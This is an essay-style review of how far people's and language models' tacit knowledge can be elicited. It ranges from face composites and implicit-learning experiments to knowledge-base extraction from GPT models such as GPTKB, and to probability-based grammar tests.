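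Frowd and colleagues report that people correctly named about 25% of composites made with the EvoFIT program after a two-day delay when the program blurred the hair, ears and neck while witnesses selected faces. This rose to 45% when the program added these features only at the end. Witnesses who see a stranger pay a lot of attention to his hair, whereas people who know him recognise him mainly by his eyes, brows and mouth. A witness may therefore convey what she noticed quite faithfully and still produce a picture that the man's friends don't recognise.

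Frowd and colleagues calculated that the odds of a correct name were over four times as high for EvoFIT as for feature systems, after allowing for differences such as the delay and the type of interview. Odds are correct responses divided by all other responses. If people correctly name 5% of feature composites, they name 1 for every 19 failures. Four times those odds is 4 for every 19, or about 17%.

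This comparison calls for caution because only one of the 23 studies tested EvoFIT directly against a feature system, and all the data came from four British universities that had close ties with the developers. Whole-face systems also don't always do better than feature systems. An experimental version of EvoFIT did as badly as Photofit in an early test. EFIT-V, another whole-face system, had a naming rate of 20.3% in the one study that measured naming in the same way, against 26.6% for feature systems after similarly short delays. Frowd and colleagues suggest that EFIT-V may do worse because it leaves the hair in view. If so, much of EvoFIT's advantage comes from controlling what witnesses look at, rather than from letting them choose whole faces instead of parts.

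Better interviewing also helps. In the "holistic" interview, the witness first describes the man's face as usual, then thinks about his character for a minute and rates the whole face on seven qualities, such as honesty and masculinity. Frowd and colleagues found that this multiplied the odds of a correct name by about two and a half. Smith cites a rise in correct naming from 9% to 41% with a feature system. Making the ratings seems to help the witness choose the right eyes and mouth afterwards, even though they don't state anything she knows about the man. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary interview might have concluded that she couldn't convey the face.

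Even a useful composite may fail to single out one man. Smith discusses the case of Norman Simons, whom a court in Cape Town convicted of murder in 1995 after the judge noted his likeness to a composite. Psychologists in Cape Town later showed people this composite with photographs of 50 men of similar ethnic appearance, including Simons. They put a plaster on the same part of every face so that his scar would not identify him. Participants chose Simons third most often. This doesn't settle whether he was guilty, but it shows that the composite fitted at least two other men at least as well as it fitted him.

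### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

Asking for a description may also change what the researcher wants to measure. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a short film of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. All then tried to find him among eight photographs. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

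Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment twice, each time in more than 20 laboratories following a common plan. Describing the robber immediately after the film, 20 minutes before the line-up, reduced participants' correct choices by 4 percentage points. Describing him 20 minutes after the film, immediately before the line-up, reduced them by 16 points. So the effect is real, but it is smaller than in the first experiment and depends heavily on timing.

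The change in timing gave participants in the second version longer to forget the face before describing it, and less time to recover from describing it before the line-up. If forgetting matters, people may be replacing a good visual memory with their own poor description. If recovery matters, describing the face may temporarily make them examine features one at a time, an effect similar to that on Polanyi's pianist, who stumbles when he thinks about his fingers. Because both intervals changed together, these experiments can't show which explanation is right.

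Greater caution, rather than worse memory, could also explain this result. The robber was always in the line-up, but participants were allowed to answer that he wasn't. Struggling to describe him may have made them less confident and so more likely to give that answer, even if they remembered his face just as well. To rule this out, researchers also need line-ups without the robber, where greater caution would produce fewer mistakes.

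Later experiments on verbal overshadowing have had mixed results, and in some, describing the face even helped. Building a composite doesn't seem to do the same harm. Frowd and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people who had built one were 1.6 times better at identifying the target. In an experiment with a staged crime and a realistic delay, building a composite made no difference to later identifications, whether witnesses used a feature system or a whole-face system. The police therefore have little reason to stop asking for descriptions. But a psychologist comparing what people can say about a face with how well they recognise it should sometimes test recognition first.

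### A code for faces in the monkey brain

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, looked for a description of faces in the brain. They recorded about 200 neurons in regions of macaque monkeys' brains that respond mainly to faces while the monkeys looked at artificial faces. A program drew each face from a list of 50 numbers. Of these, 25 set the face's shape, such as the distance between the eyes, and 25 set its appearance, such as the pattern of light and dark on the skin.

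For many of the neurons, the firing rate was roughly *w · x + b*, where *x* is the list of 50 numbers for a face, *w* is that neuron's list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Like a probe, each of these neurons therefore measures how far a face lies along one direction. If two faces differ by a list *d* for which *w · d* = 0, the neuron responds to both in the same way, however different they look to us.

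One neuron therefore can't identify a face, but 200 neurons with different weights give 200 equations for 50 unknown numbers. Chang and Tsao used some of the faces to work out how to calculate the numbers from the firing rates. They then applied this calculation to faces they had left out, and the program drew the results. The drawings looked very much like the faces the monkeys had seen.

This was a remarkable result, but the task was easier because the program had made every face from 50 numbers. The researchers had to recover only those numbers, not everything that can vary in a real face. The experiment also doesn't show that the brain uses these particular 50. One could turn them into 50 new numbers by any reversible set of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, adjust each neuron's weights to match, and predict the firing rates equally well.

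Such a code may state what someone knows about a face, or it may only explain how she recognises it. The case for calling it a statement is stronger than it was for the printed weights of the face-recognition network, because "His face has the values 0.8, −1.3, 0.2", continued to 50 numbers, describes the man rather than a brain. It also fits into a few lines, though the reader needs the program that turns the numbers into a picture, much as a reader of Polish needs to know the language.

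But the researchers read the numbers from monkeys while they were looking at the faces, so they learned what was on the screen, not what the monkeys knew about anyone. A woman's knowledge of her old schoolteacher's face lasts when she isn't looking at him. To state that knowledge in this code, someone would have to recover the values for his face from her memory, say how far a face can differ from them before she stops recognising it as his, and show that changing the values in her brain changes whom she recognises.

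Polanyi would probably have counted the neurons among the things we attend from, because he thought we have a subsidiary awareness even of neural traces in the brain. Thornton finds this implausible. In *Tacit knowledge* he argues that Polanyi needed the claim only because he assumed we always recognise one thing by relying on another. Thornton thinks there is sometimes no informative answer to how we recognise something. He seems to be right that nobody is aware of their neurons. On his view, the rule *w · x + b* explains how a person's brain tells faces apart without stating anything the person knew. The 50 numbers are different, because they describe the face, and the person may well know how the face looks.

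People can already convey numbers of this kind without knowing that they exist. When a witness uses EvoFIT, her choices determine a list of numbers that she couldn't have stated herself, and the software uses them to draw a face like the one she saw.

### How many answers would pick out one face

Suppose a witness wants to single out one face among a million, all equally likely. Each correct answer to a yes/no question that splits the remaining faces in half provides one bit of information. She needs about 20 such answers, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Four correct choices, each from 32 pictures, would convey as much, because 32⁴ is the same number. This is one reason choosing among pictures is so much quicker than answering questions in words.

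Real witnesses make mistakes. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and yes and no are equally likely, it carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. For *p* = 0.8 this comes to about 0.28, so she needs at least 20 ÷ 0.28, or 72 answers. That is a minimum, which assumes a very well-designed set of questions. A researcher who wanted to be nearly certain of the right face would ask more.

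An interviewer could get 72 answers from a witness, though it would be tedious. So Polanyi's remark that we can recognise a face among a million doesn't by itself show that we know too much to put into words. A witness may also need to give far fewer than 20 bits. Smith says an eyewitness in Bolivia made a childlike drawing of a man suspected of murdering a taxi driver. It showed little besides thick, straight hair parted down the middle, yet the police found the man and a court convicted him. If only 50 men could have committed the crime, 6 bits would be enough to tell them apart.

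The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but facial features aren't. A man with grey eyebrows probably has grey hair, so asking about both adds less than asking about two unrelated features. The witness's mistakes may not be independent either. If she wrongly remembers a narrow nose, she will get every question about the nose wrong, and repeating them won't help. Above all, the calculation assumes that there are 72 questions she can answer correctly four times out of five. Research on descriptions gives little reason to expect that accuracy on questions about separate features, but the EvoFIT results make it more plausible for choices between whole faces.

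Twenty bits would pick out one photograph from a file of a million, but the woman knows more than that about her teacher's face. She can also recognise him from the side, in bad light, or with a beard he never wore at school.

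## What trained people can answer about their own skill

No full account exists of what a woman has learned about her old schoolteacher's face, so nobody can check her answers about it against one. Psychologists avoid this problem by teaching people something new. They design a task that follows a hidden rule, let people practise, measure their performance, and then question them about the rule. Since the psychologists made up the rule, they know which answers are right. In many of these experiments, people get better at the task but still answer badly. Psychologists who think the learners were unaware of what they were learning call this implicit learning.

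### Running a sugar factory

In one well-known task, the participant manages a simulated sugar factory. On each trial she chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation that determines the output:

*Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁*

Here *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, *P* is the output in thousands of tons, and *t* is the number of the trial. *P* can't go below 1 or above 12, and on about two-thirds of the trials the computer also moves it up or down by 1 at random. If the factory has just produced 5,000 tons, 700 workers will produce 9,000, because 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. But if the participant employs 700 workers again, output falls back to 5,000. She sees the workforce and the output but not the equation.

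In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people control systems of this kind and then fill in a written questionnaire about them. Practice improved people's control of the systems but not their answers, and verbal instruction improved only their answers.

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994), a critical review of such experiments, describes a version in which people try to get a computer "person" to be friendly. People hit the target more often in their second 30 trials than in their first 30, but scored no higher on the questionnaire after the second block than after the first. Another group received instructions between two blocks of trials that more or less put the equation into words. They did no better at control, much like a beginner who has memorised Polanyi's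 bicycle formula.

Berry and Broadbent found that people did get better at control when they received instructions and also had to talk aloud while working. Talking aloud without instructions affected neither control nor the answers. Presumably, talking aloud made the instructed people apply what they had been told to each decision. If so, some explicit knowledge that seems ineffective may help once people use it.

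Berry and Broadbent also found that people who were better at control tended to be worse at answering questions. According to Buchner and colleagues, nine of the ten correlations between the two scores were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one of the ten was reliably below zero individually. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning, only one of which they can report on, and that each interferes with the other.

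### Judging strings of letters

In 1967, Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning", had people learn an artificial grammar. The grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string, such as MTTV or VXM. Participants memorised a series of these strings, then judged whether each of 44 new strings fitted the rules. They judged 79% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but they couldn't report the rules.

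Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism for working out rules. On this account, their knowledge was tacit in both Chomsky's sense and Polanyi's, like a native speaker's knowledge of grammar.

### Two conditions for calling knowledge unreportable

Shanks and St. John think that poor answers show very little unless the questions meet two conditions. Their Information Criterion requires that the questions be about the information that drives performance. Their Sensitivity Criterion requires that the questions bring out all the relevant knowledge that people are aware of. Because it is hard to prove that a test is exhaustive, in practice Shanks and St. John require only that the questions bring out conscious knowledge at least as well as the performance test does.

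Questioning can miss what people know if it asks about the wrong information, as an experiment from the 1950s shows. People said any words they liked, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. They produced more and more plural nouns but couldn't say what prompted the murmur. In 1961 the psychologist Don Dulany showed that they had a theory that they should keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who says "emeralds", hears the murmur and stays with jewels will probably say "rubies" next, which is another plural. The theory was wrong, but it guided them and they could state it. An experimenter who asked only about plurals would have classed them as unaware.

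A test's sensitivity depends on how much it helps people remember. People who can't recall a word from a list often recognise it when they see it, and Shanks and St. John cite an experiment in which recognition tests detected words that free recall had missed, but never the other way round. A questionnaire filled in after the task resembles free recall, because people no longer have the screen, the keys and the rhythm of the trials to remind them. They may also think that the experimenter wants only rules, and so not report fragments of knowledge. The fairest comparison is to question people in the same setting as the task and change only the instructions.

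These conditions are strict, but an experiment can meet them. In a study by Peter Lovibond, people saw pictures of flowers or mushrooms, one of which came before an electric shock. As they watched, they moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. People who showed no sign of connecting the picture with the shock, either with the pointer or in an interview afterwards, didn't sweat more when they saw it. Sweating more would have been good evidence that they had learned something they couldn't report. The result gives some reason to doubt the experiment with nonsense syllables and shocks that Polanyi took as proof, although people in that experiment saw the syllables only briefly, while Lovibond's subjects could see the pictures clearly.

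### What the factory questionnaire could miss

Suppose a participant in the sugar factory task employs 900 workers every time, perhaps because 900 is about as far up the range of workers as the 9,000-ton target is up the range of output. By the equation, each output is then 18,000 tons minus the previous one. If output is at 9,000 tons, it stays near there. If it is at 6,000, it alternates between 6,000 and 12,000 until the random changes bring it closer to the target.

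Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who did this. The simulated managers hit the target on about 10 trials out of 30, counting 8,000 to 10,000 tons as a hit, as the experimenters did. The 38 real participants in their first experiment managed about 8 in their first block and 9 in their second. So a participant could do slightly better than average while ignoring what the factory was doing.

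A typical item on the questionnaire gave the current output and a new number of workers, and the participant had to choose the next output from the 12 possible values. Someone who has always employed 900 workers has never seen what 400 do, so she'll have to guess at most of these questions. She could explain her method in one sentence ("employ 900 workers every time"), but from her answers the experimenter would conclude that she runs the factory fairly well without being able to say how. When Buchner and colleagues asked participants an open question about how they had approached the task, five of the 38 described roughly this method.

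This is a failure of the Information Criterion, and the same failure could explain why good managers did worse on the questionnaire. A manager who keeps output near the target sees the same few situations repeatedly, while a bad one sees a wider range. There are 144 combinations of output and workforce, and participants met only about 20 different transitions from one output to the next in a block of 30 trials. In the second block, those who met more transitions hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Participants got 56% of the questions right when they had met the situation described, and 39% when they hadn't. Both figures are higher than guessing would give, which is at most 25% when answers one step out are accepted, as they were here.

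The overall correlation between control and answers in this experiment was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. It was −0.73 among 28 participants whom Buchner and colleagues looked at separately, but a statistical procedure had picked out these 28 by their scores on the same two measures, so I wouldn't put much weight on that figure.

The results of their second experiment also partly contradicted their predictions. They gave some people a new target in each block, so that these people would meet more situations, and expected them to answer more questions. This group answered fewer, perhaps because they had met too many situations to remember any of them well. What people see while they practise clearly affects what they can answer, but seeing more doesn't always help them answer more.

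Dianne Berry, who ran the original experiments with Donald Broadbent, co-wrote this reanalysis. It deals only with the negative correlations and doesn't explain why practice improved control without improving the answers at all. To explain this, Shanks and St. John suggest that people learn many separate pairings of a situation with a response, and that the questions didn't cover these pairings. This is plausible, but it's a conjecture about how people would have answered questions that the experimenters never asked.

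Other experiments suggest that reports aren't always poor. In one version of the computer "person" task, the reply depended only on what the participant had just entered, and people described the system very accurately. When the reply depended on their entry one trial earlier, their descriptions were very poor. Penelope Sanderson found that people's ideas about a complex transport system changed a great deal before their answers became much more accurate, so a questionnaire that counts only right answers can miss learning in progress.

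### What people had learned about the letters

Reber's participants couldn't report the rules of the grammar, but they may never have learned them. They could have done well by remembering which pairs of letters appeared in the strings they memorised. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 by showing trained people single pairs of letters and asking how familiar they were. People rated only 3 of the 25 pairs they had seen before as less familiar than any of the new ones. When they judged whole strings, they were good at rejecting those that contained an illegal pair and much worse at rejecting those that put legal pairs in an illegal order, scoring 22 and 7 respectively on a scale where 0 means guessing.

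Reber himself had evidence of this kind from 1978, when he and Rhianon Allen asked people to justify their judgements as they made them. People gave justifications for 821 of 2,000 strings, mostly mentioning pairs of letters, especially the first pair. So people who can't state the rules can often say why they rejected a particular string.

Some of the evidence still favours Reber. People who had studied strings of letters were later about 5 percentage points better at judging sequences of musical tones that followed the same grammar, and memory for pairs of letters can't explain that. Shanks and St. John reply that such a small improvement might come from noticing something simple, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, which people could perhaps report if asked. In another study, trained people stopped from time to time to tell an imaginary partner how to judge the strings.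 Other people who followed these instructions did worse than those who had given them. So the instructions left something out, though a better question might have elicited it.

### Recognising without being able to explain

One objection to using recognition tests in this way is that a participant may pick the right pair of letters on a hunch, and the hunch may come from the knowledge that she can't report. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* discusses this objection for a visual search task and concedes that its data don't rule it out. But the paper also points out that researchers usually conclude that learning was unconscious because people failed a test of awareness. If passing the test is also compatible with unconscious learning, we can't learn much from the test either way.

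This seems fair to me as a point about consciousness, but whether people can state what they know is a slightly different question. Someone who says that R could come after VX has stated a proposition about the grammar, even if she calls it a guess. An interviewer can therefore elicit her knowledge more easily than Reber thought, by asking about one continuation after another and writing down her answers. But she can't produce it in reply to a general question, or explain why she believes it, so eliciting it is harder than writers of ordinary questionnaires assume.

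Researchers have also become more suspicious of tests that find no awareness. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviews 73 studies of contextual cuing, a task in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards the experimenters usually show them old and new arrangements and ask which they have seen before, or remove the T and ask where it would be.

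In 78.5% of these tests of awareness, people didn't do significantly better than chance, and researchers concluded that the learning was unconscious. But if nobody had ever recognised anything, about 95% of the tests should have come out that way. In the 96 tests for which Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size, people scored on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance. If scores follow a bell curve, that means about 62% of people scored above chance instead of half. When they left out every test that was significant by itself, the effect shrank to 0.16 but didn't disappear. *Regressive research* gives the average power of these tests as about 0.2, so a typical test would detect a real effect only one time in five.

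A single small study in which people fail such a test is therefore poor evidence that they can't report what they learned. Vadillo and colleagues go further and conclude that the learning was conscious. I think this is too strong. Their average might combine a few people who recognised a lot with many who recognised nothing, and someone might recognise an arrangement even if recognising it didn't help her find the T. They also looked at only one task.

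Recent work on grammars doesn't settle the matter either. In *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024) tried to detect learning of an artificial grammar from people's reaction times, without asking for any judgement, and found no sign of it in three experiments. This is some evidence against the view that such knowledge is mainly implicit, though here too a null result doesn't prove that there was no implicit learning. *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?* reports that, among people who picked up a second language without trying to learn its grammar, those who were aware of the patterns learned more, although this difference was reliable only by the third session.

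### Giving reasons and thinking aloud

Outside the laboratory, we more often ask people why they did something than what rule they follow. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people usually answer such questions by drawing on common theories about why people behave as they do, rather than by observing their own thinking. On this view, their answers are right when the theory happens to be right.

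In the best-known example from "Telling More Than We Can Know", shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

This result is striking, but the question was hard. The experimenters knew about the effect because they could compare many shoppers. Each shopper had made only one choice, and she couldn't tell from it that she would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in a different order. She may have been able to report what she looked at and what she thought about it, but that is different from knowing what caused her choice.

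Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the most trustworthy reports come from people who say what is passing through their minds while they work, without explaining it. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head might say "four times six is twenty-four, carry the two". This may slow her down, but it shouldn't change how she does the calculation. If the researcher asks her for reasons, she has to think about things she would otherwise have ignored, and this may change what she does. If he asks her later, she may have forgotten, and if he asks how she generally does such calculations, she may offer a theory. Thinking aloud can't reveal anything that never reaches her attention, such as how she recognises a 4.

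So Ericsson and Simon would also expect poor answers from the shoppers, who had to explain a choice after making it. The disagreement is about how far such cases generalise. Berry and Broadbent's experiments fit Ericsson and Simon's view fairly well, because talking aloud by itself didn't affect how people controlled the systems. Shanks and St. John also suggest that thinking aloud might bring out uncertain knowledge that people don't mention when questioned afterwards.

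### Comparing stated weights with choices

If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people only apply common theories to themselves, people should know no more about their own choices than a well-informed observer does. To test this, a researcher needs to find out what those choices really depended on.

Suppose someone is choosing a flat and cares only about how cheap it is and how close it is to her work, each scored from 0 to 10. If she gives these the weights *w₁* and *w₂*, the value of a flat to her is *w₁* times its cheapness plus *w₂* times its closeness. Flat A scores 8 and 3, and flat B scores 4 and 6. If she prefers A, then 8*w₁* + 3*w₂* is greater than 4*w₁* + 6*w₂*, so *w₁* must be more than three-quarters of *w₂*. Another choice might show that it is less than twice *w₂*. After enough choices the researcher can estimate the weights quite well and compare them with the weights that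 she says she used. (Researchers have also worked out rules from experts' decisions in a similar way.)

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) describes five studies of this kind, in which people chose between things such as homes or films. The researchers allowed for some people using a shortcut instead of weighing everything. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as would have by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

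People were also more accurate about themselves than informed observers were, which is hard to explain if they were only applying common theories. But the researchers told people which attributes to report on, so the questions already covered the right things. The shoppers had no such list, and the position of the stockings probably wouldn't have been on one. People seem to be fairly good at saying how much they care about things they know they are considering, but they may not notice an influence they hadn't thought of.

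Parents choosing schools did less well. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights behind people's choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with one measure of how much they thought each attribute mattered. The researchers also calculated what people would have chosen had they followed the weights they thought they used, and the answer differed in 464 of 2,828 decisions, or about 16%. They regard this as too many, and for a decision about a child's school it may well be. But people's own accounts of what mattered to them would still have led to the same choice about five times out of six.

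### A language model as the interviewer

An interviewer, unlike a questionnaire, can follow up an interesting answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) used a language model as an interviewer. It questioned employees in order to write a description of a table of company data. After each reply, the model revised its description, scored it out of ten, listed what was missing, and chose whether to ask the same person another question or move on to someone else.

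The employees were simulated by GPT-4o mini, which also played the interviewer and had written the facts about the table. The researchers spread these facts through imaginary companies of 20 to 200 people, much as one might simulate the spread of a disease. One employee began with all the facts, and others picked up some of them. Each employee then received a written description of what he or she knew.

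Zuin and colleagues ran 864 simulations and report that the interviewer recovered the full knowledge in 94.9% of them. They counted the knowledge as fully recovered if the final description mentioned every column of the table, which was an easy test because the interviewer knew the columns from the start. Stricter measures gave more mixed results. A language model compared the descriptions with the originals and rated them, on a scale from 1 to 5, at an average of 4.4 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. The interviewer also rated its own work lower once it could see the original, at 6.7 instead of 7.4.

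The simulations show that such a program can piece together facts scattered among many people. In about 70% of them it never spoke to the one employee who knew everything. But every fact started as a sentence that any employee who had it could repeat when asked. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, which stays tacit only because nobody has told the right person. Zuin and colleagues say they are now trying the program on real employees at their own company and that early results are encouraging, but they give no figures.

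## Language models: answers to questions compared with choices

Zuin and colleagues had a list of the facts their interviewer could find, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers who want to know what facts a model has learned therefore usually start by asking it questions.

### Filling in blanks

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested whether language models could correctly fill gaps in sentences made from known facts. For example, a model might get a point for continuing "Dante was born in" with "Florence". Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, credit this test, called LAMA, with the idea of treating language models as stores of facts.

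A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt. A model could continue "Dante was born in" with "1265", which is true but earns no point, whereas "The city where Dante was born is" rules out a date. Researchers therefore wrote programs to search for wordings that elicit more correct answers. Since a better wording may always exist, these tests show only the minimum that a model knows.

They also cover only what their designers thought to ask, much as the sugar factory questionnaire missed the managers who always employed 900 workers. LAMA has about 50,000 questions, but a model may contain a lot of knowledge about art periods or people's hobbies that none of them elicits.

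### GPTKB

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues used a model's own answers to choose the next questions. They first asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush as triples. Each triple expresses a proposition as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". GPT-4o-mini then picked out the names among the objects, and a program queried it about each one in the same way. The program reached MIT after one step, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. The model returned an empty answer for about half of the 5.8 million names queried. Hu and colleagues then merged relations that differed only in wording, which cut the number of relations from 788,000 to 567,000.

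This produced GPTKB, a collection of 101 million triples about 2.9 million people, places, films and other things. Building it took 27 hours and cost $3,500.

GPTKB contains too many claims to check by hand, so Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 of its triples, searched the web for each, and had a different language model compare it with the first five results. The results confirmed 31% of the triples, while 7% were false and 1% implausible. The other 61% were plausible but unconfirmed, so the share of true triples could be anywhere from about 31% to 92%. Some of the things in GPTKB don't exist. For instance, GPT-4o-mini made up fictional characters by counting upwards, listing both an Agent 71 and an Agent 72.

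The number of facts GPT-4o-mini stated about a subject depended heavily on the request. At first, it gave about as many for little-known people as for Einstein, so Hu and colleagues added guidelines on how many to give for better-known and lesser-known subjects. The model then gave exactly 10 triples for 860,000 subjects and exactly 50 for another 66,000. It is unlikely to know exactly ten things about each of 860,000 subjects, and more probably wrote until it reached a round number.

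Asking a model the same question again brings out more information. Hu and colleagues repeated the question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs, the model gave about 21 triples each time, and together these answers contained 79 different triples. Some of the 79 state the same fact in other words, but a single answer still seems to leave out a good part of what the model would state on another occasion.

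### Later versions and their accuracy

The project has had two successors. The first, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), questioned GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) checked the results. The second, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), questioned GPT-5.1 over 70 days.

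| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| People, places and other subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |

Better models probably explain only part of the rise in accuracy, because the judging also changed. Language models judged the first two versions, while a person judged 200 triples from the third. The judges of GPTKB 2.0 also saw a one-sentence description of each subject. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that a language model judged 92.8% of triples true with these descriptions, but only 80% without them. A description helps a judge tell whether a triple is about Munich the city or *Munich* the film. But a language model wrote the descriptions,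 so they may also make false triples look true.

Earlier versions of GPTKB had a serious problem with confusing things that share a name. When Hu and colleagues distinguished things by name alone, the knowledge base listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, while the actual number is 21. These mistakes come from combining the model's answers badly, so each answer may have been correct.

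Ghosh and colleagues contrast their 75% with the 90.2% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Part of the gap may arise because models, like people, are better at recognising a right answer than producing one.

Their audit also found that whether a model can state a fact linking two things depends on which one the question mentions. If GPTKB v1.5 lists A as married to B, it should also list B as married to A, but it does so in only 16% of cases. Ghosh and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no name 13% of the time and made one up in the remaining cases. We would expect a person who told us that Anna's husband is Piotr to be able to name Piotr's wife. Someone who asked the model only about Piotr would wrongly conclude that it had no information about the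 marriage.

### When to stop asking

In principle, the questioning ends when the answers contain no new names. Hu and colleagues stopped the first GPTKB ten steps from Vannevar Bush, so nobody knows how long the questioning would have continued. GPTKB 2.0 also seems to have stopped early, because the questioning produced 1.6 million subjects but covered only around 1 million of them.

Giordano and Razniewski tried narrower topics, such as ancient Babylon. When they questioned GPT-4.1-mini in English with their standard settings, all 30 runs on three topics ended. A typical run on Babylon took three hours and found about 1,670 names. But in Italian, German and French, the runs were still going after 96 hours. The model kept adding variants, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Three of the five other models they tried didn't stop either.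 One of these, Llama 4 Scout, had produced 440,000 names after 96 hours, including Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947.

A model may keep answering long after it has run out of knowledge, and a run that ends may still have missed a lot. On average, two English runs on Babylon with identical settings shared only about a third of their combined names, although 58% of the names in one run had a very close match in the other. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) distinguishes finding one fact from finding all the facts on a topic and recognising that the search is complete.

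In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) estimated how much such lists leave out. They had 20 models list facts about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and compared the lists with facts taken from each subject's article and up to 20 web pages. No model stated more than 35% of these facts. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, stated 26%, and the sources supported 67% of what it stated. The models may well have known many of the other facts and been able to give them in reply to more specific questions, so Giordano and Razniewski's term for what they measured, "stated knowledge", is sensible.

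### What a complete list would leave out

Even a complete and accurate list of everything a model would state about the world would omit most of what enables the model to write a sentence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTKB covers only encyclopedic knowledge, and that language models also have knowledge of language and of how to do things. They had to exclude such knowledge because their early attempts produced translations and facts about words. Adding rules of grammar to the list wouldn't fill the gap, since the rules a model states might differ from the rules it follows.

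The list would also leave out how strongly the model favours each answer. One model may give "Florence" a probability of 0.9 as Dante's birthplace, and another may give it 0.4 and "Rome" 0.35, but both would add the same triple to the list. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that models wrote from memory. It has the same limitation, even though its articles are in ordinary prose.

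Researchers can use a model's probabilities to capture knowledge that its answers don't show. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) defines a model's explicit knowledge as the questions and tasks for which it is likely enough to write a correct solution, and its implicit knowledge as those that an algorithm could solve using the model's probabilities. A question can be part of a model's implicit knowledge but not its explicit knowledge if the model usually answers it wrongly, yet its probabilities contain the information needed to answer it.

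### Choosing between two sentences

A simple test of this uses grammar. A researcher takes two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and calculates the probability the model assigns to each. This is a behavioural measure, because the model doesn't have to describe or judge anything.

Suppose the model gives the words of "Every child has studied" probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.002, in that order. Multiplied together, these give the sentence a probability of 1.6 in a billion. If "have" gets 0.004 in place of "has" and the other numbers stay the same, the ungrammatical sentence gets 0.08 in a billion. The model therefore rates the grammatical sentence 20 times as probable. Both probabilities are tiny, as they are for almost any particular sentence, but only their ratio matters. Because the two sentences share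 all their other words, neither length nor subject matter can explain the difference. Comparing two unrelated sentences would tell us much less, since a grammatical sentence can be improbable just because it contains an uncommon word such as "zebra".

Now suppose the researcher asks the same model whether each sentence is good English, and it gives these probabilities to "Yes" and "No":

| | Probability of the sentence | "Yes" | "No" |
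|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 1.6 in a billion | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Every child have studied | 0.08 in a billion | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the model picks the more probable answer, it will say "No" both times and be wrong about the first sentence. We might conclude from its answers that it doesn't know which verb goes with "every child", even though it would write "has" 20 times as often as "have".

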